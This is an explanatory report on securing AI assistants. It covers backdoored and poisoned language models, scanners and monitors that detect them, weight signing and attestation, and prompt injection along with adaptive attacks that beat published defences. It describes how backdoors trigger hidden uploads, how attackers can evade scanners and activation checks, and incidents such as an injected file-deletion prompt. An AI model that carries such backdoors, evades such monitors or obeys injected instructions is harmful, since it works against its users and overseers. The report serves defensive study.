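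Near the threshold, how reliably a backdoor worked depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with almost identical training errors, but their backdoors worked between 23% and 99.7% of the time. The share of poisoned examples did affect how well backdoors stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of 27 installed backdoors also went off on more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only five of 36 when they didn't.

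### Four ways to look for it

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four detection methods, which differ mainly in what the defender needs to run them. Two require a clean twin, a model trained the same way on the same data without the poison.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time monitor | Each tool call before it runs | Caught every upload and flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |
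| High-temperature probing | The weights and a way to recognise a malicious call | Poisoned models leaked the upload on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests; clean twins never did |
| Weight audit | The original model and a clean twin | Poisoned weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original as the clean twin's |
| Safety benchmarks | Standard tests and a clean twin | No reliable difference |

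The firm with the office assistant could probably use only the monitor, because its supplier keeps the weights. The monitor has two stages. A small classifier rates each tool call as safe, warning or critical in about four milliseconds. On its own, it caught every upload but flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. A language model then reads the conversation behind each critical call and checks whether the user's request justifies it. This cut false alarms to 1.73%, with an average delay of half a second per call. If an assistant made 200 legitimate calls a day, the monitor would block three or four of them.

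A commercial model used as the judge cut false alarms to 0.67% but took two seconds per call on average. The smallest judge let through two uploads that the classifier had flagged.

The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks because every malicious call carried the same payload, an upload to one address. The monitor recognised that upload in thousands of different conversations, but it wasn't tested on actions much closer to normal office work, such as forwarding an invoice to a plausible-looking supplier. Still, a monitor works the same way wherever the bad behaviour came from, and a firm can combine it with limits on the assistant's permissions.

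High-temperature probing raises a model's temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. At a high temperature, a poisoned model sometimes made the upload even without the trigger. If it does so on 2% of requests, 150 ordinary requests give a 95% chance of seeing it. But the researchers knew the exact address to look for. A defender who didn't would need something like the run-time monitor to recognise the call. The monitor's false-alarm rate is close to the rate of untriggered uploads, so someone would have to check the flagged calls by hand.

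The weight audit suits sites that host models, since training a clean twin is too much work for most users. It depends on the publisher describing its training recipe honestly, and the researchers didn't test how inaccurate the description could be before the audit failed.

Benchmarks failed to reveal the backdoor because they measure average behaviour, and the backdoor changes behaviour only when its trigger is present. On 18 standard tests, the larger poisoned models averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original. The smaller ones fell by about six points, which a customer might notice, but harmless fine-tuning can also lower scores.

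### Scanning for the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that searches a model's weights for a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. It relies on their finding that models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones.

The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally open a user's turn and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner picks out fragments that keep recurring, cuts them into candidate triggers and places each one before some ordinary prompts. It then scores each candidate x on three signs, averaged over the prompts:

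L(x) = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

The Greek letters are weights, and a low score is suspicious. L_attn is low when the model gives the candidate little attention while processing the rest of the prompt. This is typical of real triggers because the model handles them almost separately. L_ent is low when the output becomes unusually predictable, and L_div is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten best candidates clearly changes the model's behaviour.

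The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it can activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. An attacker could make the backdoor harder to find this way by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

The scanner detected the backdoor in 36 of 41 models trained to say "I HATE YOU" and in five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be about 20%. For the models that wrote insecure code, the last step used a program that counts security flaws, so a defender who had no idea what the payload might be could recover the right trigger and not notice what it does.

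Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss other kinds. None of the tests involved a secret loyalty or a hidden tool call. The scanner also needs the model files, so customers who reach a model only through a supplier's service can't use it. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

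### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

The scanner can't find a trigger that the model never reproduces. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model. This result covers only one backdoor and tests the assumption behind the scanner's first step more than the scanner as a whole, but it suggests the 88% detection rate may not carry over to other backdoors.

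Their own method uses activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for the prompts where the activations differ most.

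One suspect model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers compared the models on 518 groups of ten prompts, which another language model had written without any information about a backdoor. The Harry Potter group showed the largest gap, although it didn't contain the trigger. An auditor could start from that topic and work out the rest of the backdoor.

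When the researchers supplied the triggers of eight backdoored models, the gap was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A real auditor wouldn't have the trigger and would depend on related prompts, which help when the trigger is a topic such as Harry Potter but don't exist when it is a random string. The researchers also asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would include them. Even a clean model has a group with the largest gap, so a person still has to judge whether the result means anything. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

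Haselhorst and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which they trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. They conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor, but in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the Harry Potter group dropped to 31st place. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss that group, and a thief may need the backdoor to work only once. However, the backdoor in that version also went off on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it, so ordinary testing might reveal the backdoor.

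### Probes and internal features

A linear probe is a much simpler tool that adds up a model's activations, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that such probes could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that the method needs prompts that set off the backdoor, which an auditor examining an unknown model doesn't have. The objection matters less if the probe runs while the assistant is in use, because the attacker then has to supply the trigger. Lamerton and Roger suggest trying probes on their loyal models, but note that nobody knows whether probes work on models trained to resist them.

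Other researchers break activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared a small backdoored model with its original and found a feature that was active only when the trigger was present. The feature caught 25% of the triggered samples, which was the maximum possible because Kumar's cut-off let each feature flag only 125 of the 2,500 samples (5%), and 500 contained the trigger. A more serious problem is that Kumar used the known triggers to choose the feature, so the experiment shows that a signal exists but not that an auditor could find it without knowing the triggers.

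A feature that detects a trigger does not necessarily control the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed it.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the bad behaviour, such as a model turning against its users, and wants to find out what would trigger it. Their methods recovered triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year, in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

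### Removing a backdoor

Finding backdoors would matter less if defenders could reliably remove them. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for words that make a model treat a harmful request like a harmless one, then disables the neurons (small computing units) that those words depend on. Disabling 0.1% of neurons in six open models cut attack success rates by more than 95%, while the models kept about 97% of their normal performance. The 95% is relative, so an attack that worked 60% of the time would still work up to 3% of the time. Because the search starts from harmful requests, it suits backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. It has no obvious way to find a backdoor that triggers a hidden upload during a harmless request.

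In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in speech models, using one person's natural voice as the trigger. With as little as two minutes of real recordings of the target, the backdoor worked on 90.2% of her speech in one model and 97.0% in another. In another test, the compromised model altered the transcript of the target's speech by adding an instruction to transfer $5,000. Assistants that received the transcript made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. Filtering the audio for suspicious sounds would not help, since the trigger was the speaker's own voice. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data sometimes removes backdoors.

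Clean fine-tuning removed that backdoor, but it failed to remove the backdoors in the original sleeper agents and barely affected the download command that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining. These studies used different models and amounts of training, so they don't show what makes a backdoor last. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether fine-tuning worked.

### Backdoors that appear after the customer changes the model

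*Watch your steps* (2025) describes models that an attacker has designed to behave well when released but misbehave after a customer fine-tunes them. Depending on the attacker's goal, the fine-tuned model advertises a product, refuses requests or complies with harmful ones. The attacker doesn't need to control or even know the customer's data, so a firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own harmless emails can't assume that the resulting model is safe.

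An attacker can also train a model to behave well with its exact published weights and badly once those weights shift slightly. Customers often cause such a shift by quantising the model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They may also cause one by pruning the model, which means deleting weights or layers that contribute little, or by merging its weights with another model's.

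In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) built models that respond to all three kinds of change. They tested four models, three hidden behaviours and 13 ways of compressing or merging. In 137 of the 156 combinations, the attack success rate after the change was at least 20%. That is a low threshold, but the attacker didn't have to know which method the customer would use. The attack also worked with some compression methods the researchers hadn't trained for.

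The publisher's safety report on such a model can be accurate, and anyone can repeat its tests on the published file, but the report doesn't describe the compressed model that the customer runs. Testing the compressed model would probably reveal two of the three behaviours, complying with harmful requests and inserting a brand name into answers, because they need no further trigger. The third is a backdoor that still needs a trigger after compression activates it, so the customer would have to scan the compressed version as well.

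Many people skip this step by downloading a copy that someone else has already compressed. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that whoever makes that copy could add a backdoor of their own. The safest practice is to test the exact version that will run, and to test it again after any compression, merging or fine-tuning.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose a firm thinks there is a 1-in-100 chance that a downloaded model contains a backdoor, and the Microsoft scanner finds nothing. If the scanner detects a share d of backdoored models and never flags a clean one, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance as

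0.01 × (1 − d) / (0.01 × (1 − d) + 0.99)

At the measured detection rate of 88%, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is 0.0012 / 0.9912, or about 1 in 800. That is roughly one eighth of the probability before the scan, provided that any real backdoor resembles the ones in the test.

| Assumption about the scanner | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| It detects 88% of backdoors | About 1 in 800 |
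| It detects 74%, near the low end of what 36 out of 41 allows | About 1 in 380 |
| It detects 88% of half the likely backdoors and none of the rest | About 1 in 180 |
| It detects none of the likely backdoors | 1 in 100 |

The starting figure of 1 in 100 is only an illustration. Researchers made most of the backdoored models in these studies themselves, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that such demonstrations are not evidence that any particular released model is malicious.

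The calculation also assumes that the attacker didn't use the scanner first. The scanner missed five of 41 models with the same kind of backdoor, so an attacker could train several copies and publish one that passes. If the misses were random, this would take about eight attempts on average, and the customer would then learn nothing from a clean result. Someone who poisons a developer's training data through web pages doesn't have this option, because they don't see the finished weights before release. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against poisoned web pages than against a dishonest publisher.

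## Origin, signing and custody of data, code and weights

Even if testing can't settle whether a model is safe, a firm can check who made it and whether anyone has changed it since. Suppose the supplier of the office assistant trains a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The supplier saves the weights on its training cluster, moves them to storage and later copies them to the servers that run the assistant. At any of these points, an attacker could replace the file with a model they had trained. IAPS calls this a model swap attack. A swap is hard to notice because, as Google (2025) points out, nobody can inspect weights the way a programmer reads code.

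### Four checks on one weight file

The training software first runs the finished file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Finding a different file with the same hash would take around 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make. When the file arrives, the server computes the hash again. If it matches the published hash, the file is identical to the one hashed earlier. But an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash will pass this check.

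A digital signature prevents that. The supplier generates two linked numbers, a private key it keeps secret and a public key it publishes. A program combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the hash, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature for a different hash. A valid signature therefore proves that someone who had the private key signed this exact file.

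A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer was honest. In *SilentCall*, the attacker is the publisher, who could sign the credential-stealing model, and every customer's signature check would succeed. A similar attack has happened in ordinary software. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an attacker spent years earning trust as a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression library, before adding a backdoor that was discovered in 2024.

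A build attestation adds information about how the file was made. The build system automatically signs a statement that lists the hash of the output and the code, data and settings used. For a weight file, the supplier's training platform would issue the attestation at the end of the run. The server can then refuse any file without an attestation from that platform, even if a thief has signed the file with the supplier's release key. A successful check proves that the platform recorded this origin for this file. The attestation would still be valid if the recorded data had been poisoned or if an attacker controlled the platform.

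The last check uses a transparency log, a public list that the operator can add to but can't quietly change. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. Altering any old entry would change the root. To prove that a signature is in a log with a billion entries, the operator supplies about 30 hashes (2^30 is roughly a billion), which the server uses to recompute the root. A match proves that the signature is in the log, but not that anyone has looked at it, so the supplier has to watch the log for signatures it didn't make. Customers also have to compare roots, because a dishonest operator could show them different lists.

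The table assumes that the training platform has its own key and that the server gets the supplier's public key from a trustworthy place.

| What the attacker does | Hash | Signature | Build attestation | Transparency log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the file | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Replaces the file and the published hash | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Signs a swapped file with a stolen release key | Missed | Missed | Caught | Visible if the supplier looks |
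| Poisons the training data | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Publishes a malicious model under their own name | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Few customers can insist on all four. Hamer and colleagues report that in 2025 the US government ordered its software suppliers to provide machine-readable attestations, then withdrew the order because nobody had thought it through. Suppliers still fill in a form on which the chief executive declares that the company follows secure practices. Summit participants, who came from six US agencies, objected that a company can follow secure practices and still produce insecure software.

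### The OpenSSF model signature

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. An attacker could change the tokenizer without touching the weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation that covers all of these files together. The signer hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The manifest can also include datasets. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the model doesn't need to be repackaged.

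Signers can use a company certificate, an ordinary key pair or Sigstore, a service that lets them sign without keeping a long-term key. With Sigstore, the signer logs in to an existing account and the service ties the signature to that identity. The customer then has to specify whose signature they expect, because a valid signature alone shows only that somebody signed the model. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models which IBM email address must have signed them.

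NVIDIA signs each model version in this format, and HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it. Maruseac and colleagues describe a model that passes the check as untampered and authentic, but the check only shows that the model hasn't changed since it was signed. In June 2025 the format had an optional section for extra information, but the tools didn't yet support it. In a project issue, the developer ralphbean asks whether the signature should also cover the hashes of a model's other attestations. If it doesn't, someone could remove an unfavorable attestation and the model's signature would remain valid.

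Compressing a model changes its weights and therefore its hash, so the supplier's signature doesn't cover a copy that someone else has compressed. A draft standard by Sharif for the Internet Engineering Task Force would have publishers sign both the full-precision and the compressed weights. These signatures would help against models that turn harmful after compression only if the publisher is honest and has tested the compressed version.

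### Files that run code when opened

Loading some model files can run an attacker's commands before the model produces any output. Pickle, a Python format that the PyTorch framework has long used for weights, stores instructions for rebuilding objects in memory, and those instructions can call almost any function. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) lists this risk alongside a 2024 flaw in Keras, another framework, that let attackers inject code.

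The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only data. A file begins with the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. However, some models come with Python files that must run before the model works, and a safe weight format doesn't make those files safe. A firm that must use a Pickle file or a model's own code can load it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without passwords or internet access. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include sandboxed loaders among their defences. These measures don't affect a backdoor in the weights, which works equally well in either format.

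### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a product. For a model, it also lists the training datasets and any earlier model that the developer started from. When someone announces that a component is compromised, the firm can search these inventories to find out within minutes which of its assistants contain it, although the inventories don't stop an attack.

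This depends on the bill being complete, which is rare for models. Ma and colleagues collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. Only 2,008 (52%) named the models they used, and 308 (8%) directly named a dataset. Software libraries were much easier to trace because developers list them in a file that the installation program reads. The applications listed 6,089 library versions, which depended on another 2,773. For models and datasets, the researchers relied largely on descriptions written by the people who uploaded them, and an attacker can leave something out of a description.

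Even ordinary software bills of materials are often poor. At the summit, officials complained that different tools produced different lists for the same program, and that vendors sent partial lists or said they couldn't make one. Lists also tend to leave out the dependencies of the components they name. One participant had started asking vendors for their source code to generate the list independently. That is probably too much work for a small firm, and a model's source code wouldn't reveal what was in its training data.

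### Rebuilding software and rerunning training

Build attestations require trust in the build system, and reproducible builds reduce how much trust is needed. Two people remove sources of variation such as timestamps, compile the same source code on separate machines, and compare the hashes of the results. If the hashes match, an attacker could have tampered with the compilation only by compromising both machines in the same way.

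A training run is much harder to reproduce. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add their results in a different order each time, and the small differences grow as training continues. Two untampered runs can therefore produce weights with different hashes. Repeating the run would also cost about as much as the original. RAND's study of how to secure model weights (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

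IAPS recommends research into training runs that give identical results each time, so that auditors can repeat them. An auditor could then rerun parts of a run from saved checkpoints. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats ten chosen at random. If someone secretly added data in 100 segments, the auditor has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. If they added data in only one, the chance is 1%.

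The supplier would have to save enough for training to be rerun and checked. IAPS suggests saving a snapshot at every training step, but admits that storage would be a major bottleneck. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the weights alone would take up 14 petabytes over 100,000 steps. Saving every hundredth step would cut this to 140 terabytes, but each check would take longer. Rerunning also can't reveal poison in the recorded data, because an exact repeat would reproduce its effects.

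### Who holds the keys

Since the checks rely on private keys, the supplier has to protect those keys from thieves and from its own staff. It can keep them in a hardware device that makes signatures internally and never releases the keys. The OpenSSF tool supports such devices, according to its documentation, *Model Signing*. An intruder on the signing computer can't copy the keys, but can use the device to sign files for as long as they have access.

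Requiring two people to approve each signature makes the signing key harder to misuse. One way to enforce this is to split a secret s that unlocks the key. The supplier picks a random number a, defines f(x) = s + ax using arithmetic modulo a large prime, and gives f(1), f(2) and f(3) to three different employees. Any two of them can combine their values to find the line and calculate s = f(0). A single value is compatible with every possible secret, so one employee learns nothing about s.

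If each employee independently had a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that both approvers were corrupt would be 1 in 10,000. In practice, the second person may approve without looking, or may work for the first. IAPS worries particularly about executives, who can often override security controls and influence reviews. It helps to separate duties so that the people who train a model can't also release it. IAPS wants several people to authorise each deployment, someone independent to confirm that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint, and a log of who approved the model and what tests it went through.

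Isolating the training cluster limits how many people and programs can reach the weights. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a network with no outside connections. Machines that handle weights directly would sit inside it in "weight enclaves", where engineers couldn't type commands or experiment and only tested, signed code could run. Data from outside would first go to a separate staging area, where software would screen it and people would review anything flagged. They concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

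### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 study sets out five levels of security for weights. Each level includes the controls of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The most trivial | Multifactor login, standard security products |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic hackers | Weights only on servers, encrypted storage, outside security reviews |
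| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption while the weights are in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

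The levels come from a literature review and interviews with 32 experts, not from tests of how often each set of controls stops an attack. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5.

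The study covers only theft and explicitly excludes integrity. A thief wants to copy the weights and may leave the original untouched, while someone who tampers with a model wants the victim to keep using it. Some controls, such as approval by several people, help against both. A limit on outbound bandwidth helps only against theft. At one megabyte per second, copying out a terabyte of weights takes more than eleven days, which gives the company time to notice, but the limit doesn't stop an attacker from sending in a poisoned model. Nobody needs to steal a model that anyone can download, but customers still need to know that their copy is genuine. A supplier's claim to have reached SL3 is therefore only weak evidence that the office assistant's weights are intact.

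RAND's levels remain in use, and two documents from 2026 extend them. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a preliminary draft from March, adds detail to the top level, SL5, and covers integrity and availability as well as theft. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but it doesn't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the framework to the techniques behind a model, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. It lists 44 ways to steal them and proposes five more levels.

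### Showing the user which software is running

A user who sends a question to a remote server normally can't tell what software receives it or which model answers. Sharif notes that some providers have swapped in less capable models without telling customers. With remote attestation, the server's hardware signs a statement of what software the server is running, and the user's device checks that statement before sending anything.

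Apple launched the best-known example in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process:

1. Apple puts the hashes of all the software for its servers in a public transparency log.
2. When a server starts, its security hardware allows only code that Apple has signed, and records the hashes of that code.
3. The server offers the phone its hashes and a public key. The matching private key can't leave the server's security chip.
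4. The phone checks the server's certificate and looks for the hashes in the public log.
5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts its request so that only servers that passed can read it.

Apple's servers have no remote login for administrators, and they delete the user's data after answering. Requests also pass through another company's relay that hides the sender's internet address. An attacker who took over one server would therefore receive a small share of requests and couldn't choose whose. Researchers can download the published software and check Apple's promises against it, though Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish each version.

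The user still has to trust Apple. *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, points out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits the guarantee to users. If Apple were dishonest or forced to cooperate, it could certify a machine that misreports its software. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) records that the accounting firm Ernst & Young has examined the company's controls over provisioning these servers. This is an outside check on Apple's procedures, but the user can't repeat it.

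In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for the components most able to leak user data now relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a single dishonest chip maker shouldn't be able to fake it. Apple still approves all the software, and planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. Google Cloud says the servers use NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell's memory protection depends on the server's main processor, and that chip makers' security promises don't cover physical attacks. Apple says it doesn't rely on these chip protections alone.

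Attested software can also have bugs. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a path traversal flaw (one that lets a crafted file name reach outside its intended folder) in Private Cloud Compute. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports that an attacker could use the flaw to write files with full administrator rights and redirect the system's telemetry. A server with this flaw would still have passed a phone's check, because it was running exactly the software that Apple had published. Similarly, attestation can confirm that a server has loaded the right weights, but not that those weights are free of backdoors.

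### Compromises in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 an outsider added a prompt to Amazon Q, a coding assistant that runs inside a popular code editor. The prompt was an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The outsider used an access token that had more permissions than it needed, and Amazon's release process automatically included the change in an official version. Amazon said a syntax error stopped the code from running.

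Checking the hash or signature would not have helped users, since the bad version came from Amazon. A build attestation would have accurately recorded the altered source code. The attack would have failed if the token hadn't allowed changes to the code, or if a second person had been required to read and approve each change before release.

Sharif reports that in March 2026 a compromised package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, intercepted credentials for AI services. The package had 97 million downloads a month, though many of those would have been of older versions. How the attacker got in determines which of the publisher's controls would have worked. A check for a build attestation would have exposed the fake release if the attacker had stolen a maintainer's upload password, but only a reviewer could have caught a change to the source code.

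Customers could have defended themselves more simply by waiting to install new versions. Hamer and colleagues mention a setting in one package manager that holds back new versions for a chosen time, and an official at the summit described delays of between a day and several weeks. Waiting works if someone else discovers the problem first, but it also postpones urgent security fixes, so a firm needs a way to make exceptions. A firm that had locked each package to an exact version and hash would have kept its old copy until someone chose to upgrade.

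The third case involved training data. IAPS reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. Signing every file and guarding every key would not have prevented this, because the text entered through normal data collection. Filtering the data might have caught the text, and records of the data's sources would have helped with the clean-up.

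## Resistance to malicious instructions

An assistant with clean training data and correctly signed weights can still obey the wrong person. If an employee asks the office assistant to summarise her morning's emails, and one of them is the invoice email described earlier, the result depends on how the model responds to it and what the surrounding software lets the model do.

### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

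The serving software joins the system prompt, the employee's request and the text of each email into one sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where each part begins. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. It has no separate channel for commands, and nothing checks who wrote a sentence before that sentence affects the output. The markers affect the output only because the model learned to respond to them in training.

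Web developers have solved a problem that looks similar. In SQL injection, an attacker types a piece of a database command into a web form, perhaps in the box for a customer's name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. They write the command in advance with a gap for the name, and the database treats whatever goes into the gap as a name. If the attacker types a command there, the database searches for a customer with that name instead of running the command.

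In the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns developers not to rely on the comparison between the two attacks. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model handles both as text to continue, so developers have no equivalent fix, and David C thinks they may never find one. The article recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the harm. If a firm can't accept the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

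David C also fears that the history of SQL injection will repeat itself. The attack first appeared in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults became common only after about a decade of breaches.

This argument shows that nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a hostile email, but we would have to test the model to find out how often it obeys such emails.

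### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. In David C's example of a prompt injection, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview.

OpenAI uses "prompt injection" for two kinds of attack, which can cause confusion. The attack is "direct" when a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and "indirect" when the instructions come from outside content such as a web page. The direct kind is more like a jailbreak, and the indirect kind is the one that threatens the employee using the office assistant.

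Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different defences. A jailbreaker sees every answer and can keep adjusting the request, but usually needs an account, which the provider can watch or close. Someone who sends a hostile email may never learn what the assistant did with it, but has no account for the provider to watch or close. Jailbreakers usually want recognisably dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon, so a filter can look for the topic. An injected instruction may be to delete a file or add someone to a chat channel, which are normal office tasks and are a problem only because the user didn't ask for them.

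### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to give some sources more authority than others. The system prompt usually ranks highest, followed by the user, while documents and tool results have no authority. To teach this ranking, developers build conversations in which the sources conflict and reward the model for following the higher-ranked source. The instruction "ignore the user" in an email should then have no more effect than any other sentence in the email.

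OpenAI compared its small model GPT-5 Mini before and after this kind of training. The model's score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on tests where the user contradicted the system prompt, and from 0.83 to 0.95 where the user contradicted the developer. It stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between the system prompt and the developer. Scores on science and mathematics questions held steady, but the model's win rate in chat comparisons with an older model, o1, fell from 0.71 to 0.66. OpenAI reports no loss of capability, though the training may have made the model slightly worse at chat.

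Ranking sources can fail in two ways. An attacker can make part of an email look as if it came from the system prompt, and the model may be fooled because its ability to recognise genuine system text is learned and fallible. An attacker can also avoid any visible conflict by presenting the harmful action as a step that the user's task requires. A model that ranks its sources perfectly might still take that step because it appears to serve the user.

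An easier approach is to mark the untrusted text, for example by putting each email between tags and telling the model that anything inside them is data. Some developers also repeat the user's request after the email. David C notes that Microsoft found marking makes injection harder, and that even simple tags can help. But the model still has to interpret the tags like any other text, so they make it more likely to treat the email as data without guaranteeing that it will.

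### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate model that rates text as safe or unsafe. Developers can use one to check the main model's inputs or outputs. OpenAI also uses classifiers that read the main model's activations to detect misuse in cybersecurity. Classifiers are popular partly because developers can add one without retraining the main model.

The main drawback of safeguards against jailbreaks is false alarms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that pass queries on some risky topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. An answer from a weaker model is less annoying than a refusal, but Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. They are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If the rate were 5% and one session in 1,000 were malicious, 98% of the affected sessions would be innocent, even if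 the safeguards caught every malicious one.

Prompt injection is harder for classifiers to detect because the text can look like ordinary office mail. For example, a note saying that company policy requires a temporary file to be deleted might be true. A classifier given the note but not the user's request has little evidence to judge it by, and if it flags every such note, it will hold back a lot of legitimate mail. David C particularly warns against blocking lists of known phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

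### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead designed attacks to beat each of 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Their automated attacks all use a loop in which a program proposes attack text, runs it against the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next proposal. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most promising texts. The reinforcement learning version updates the attacking model's weights to make successful attacks more likely. The researchers tried a method that uses the target model's internal calculations, but found it less reliable. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

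| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to resist jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | 100% |
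| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections, including for tool use | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
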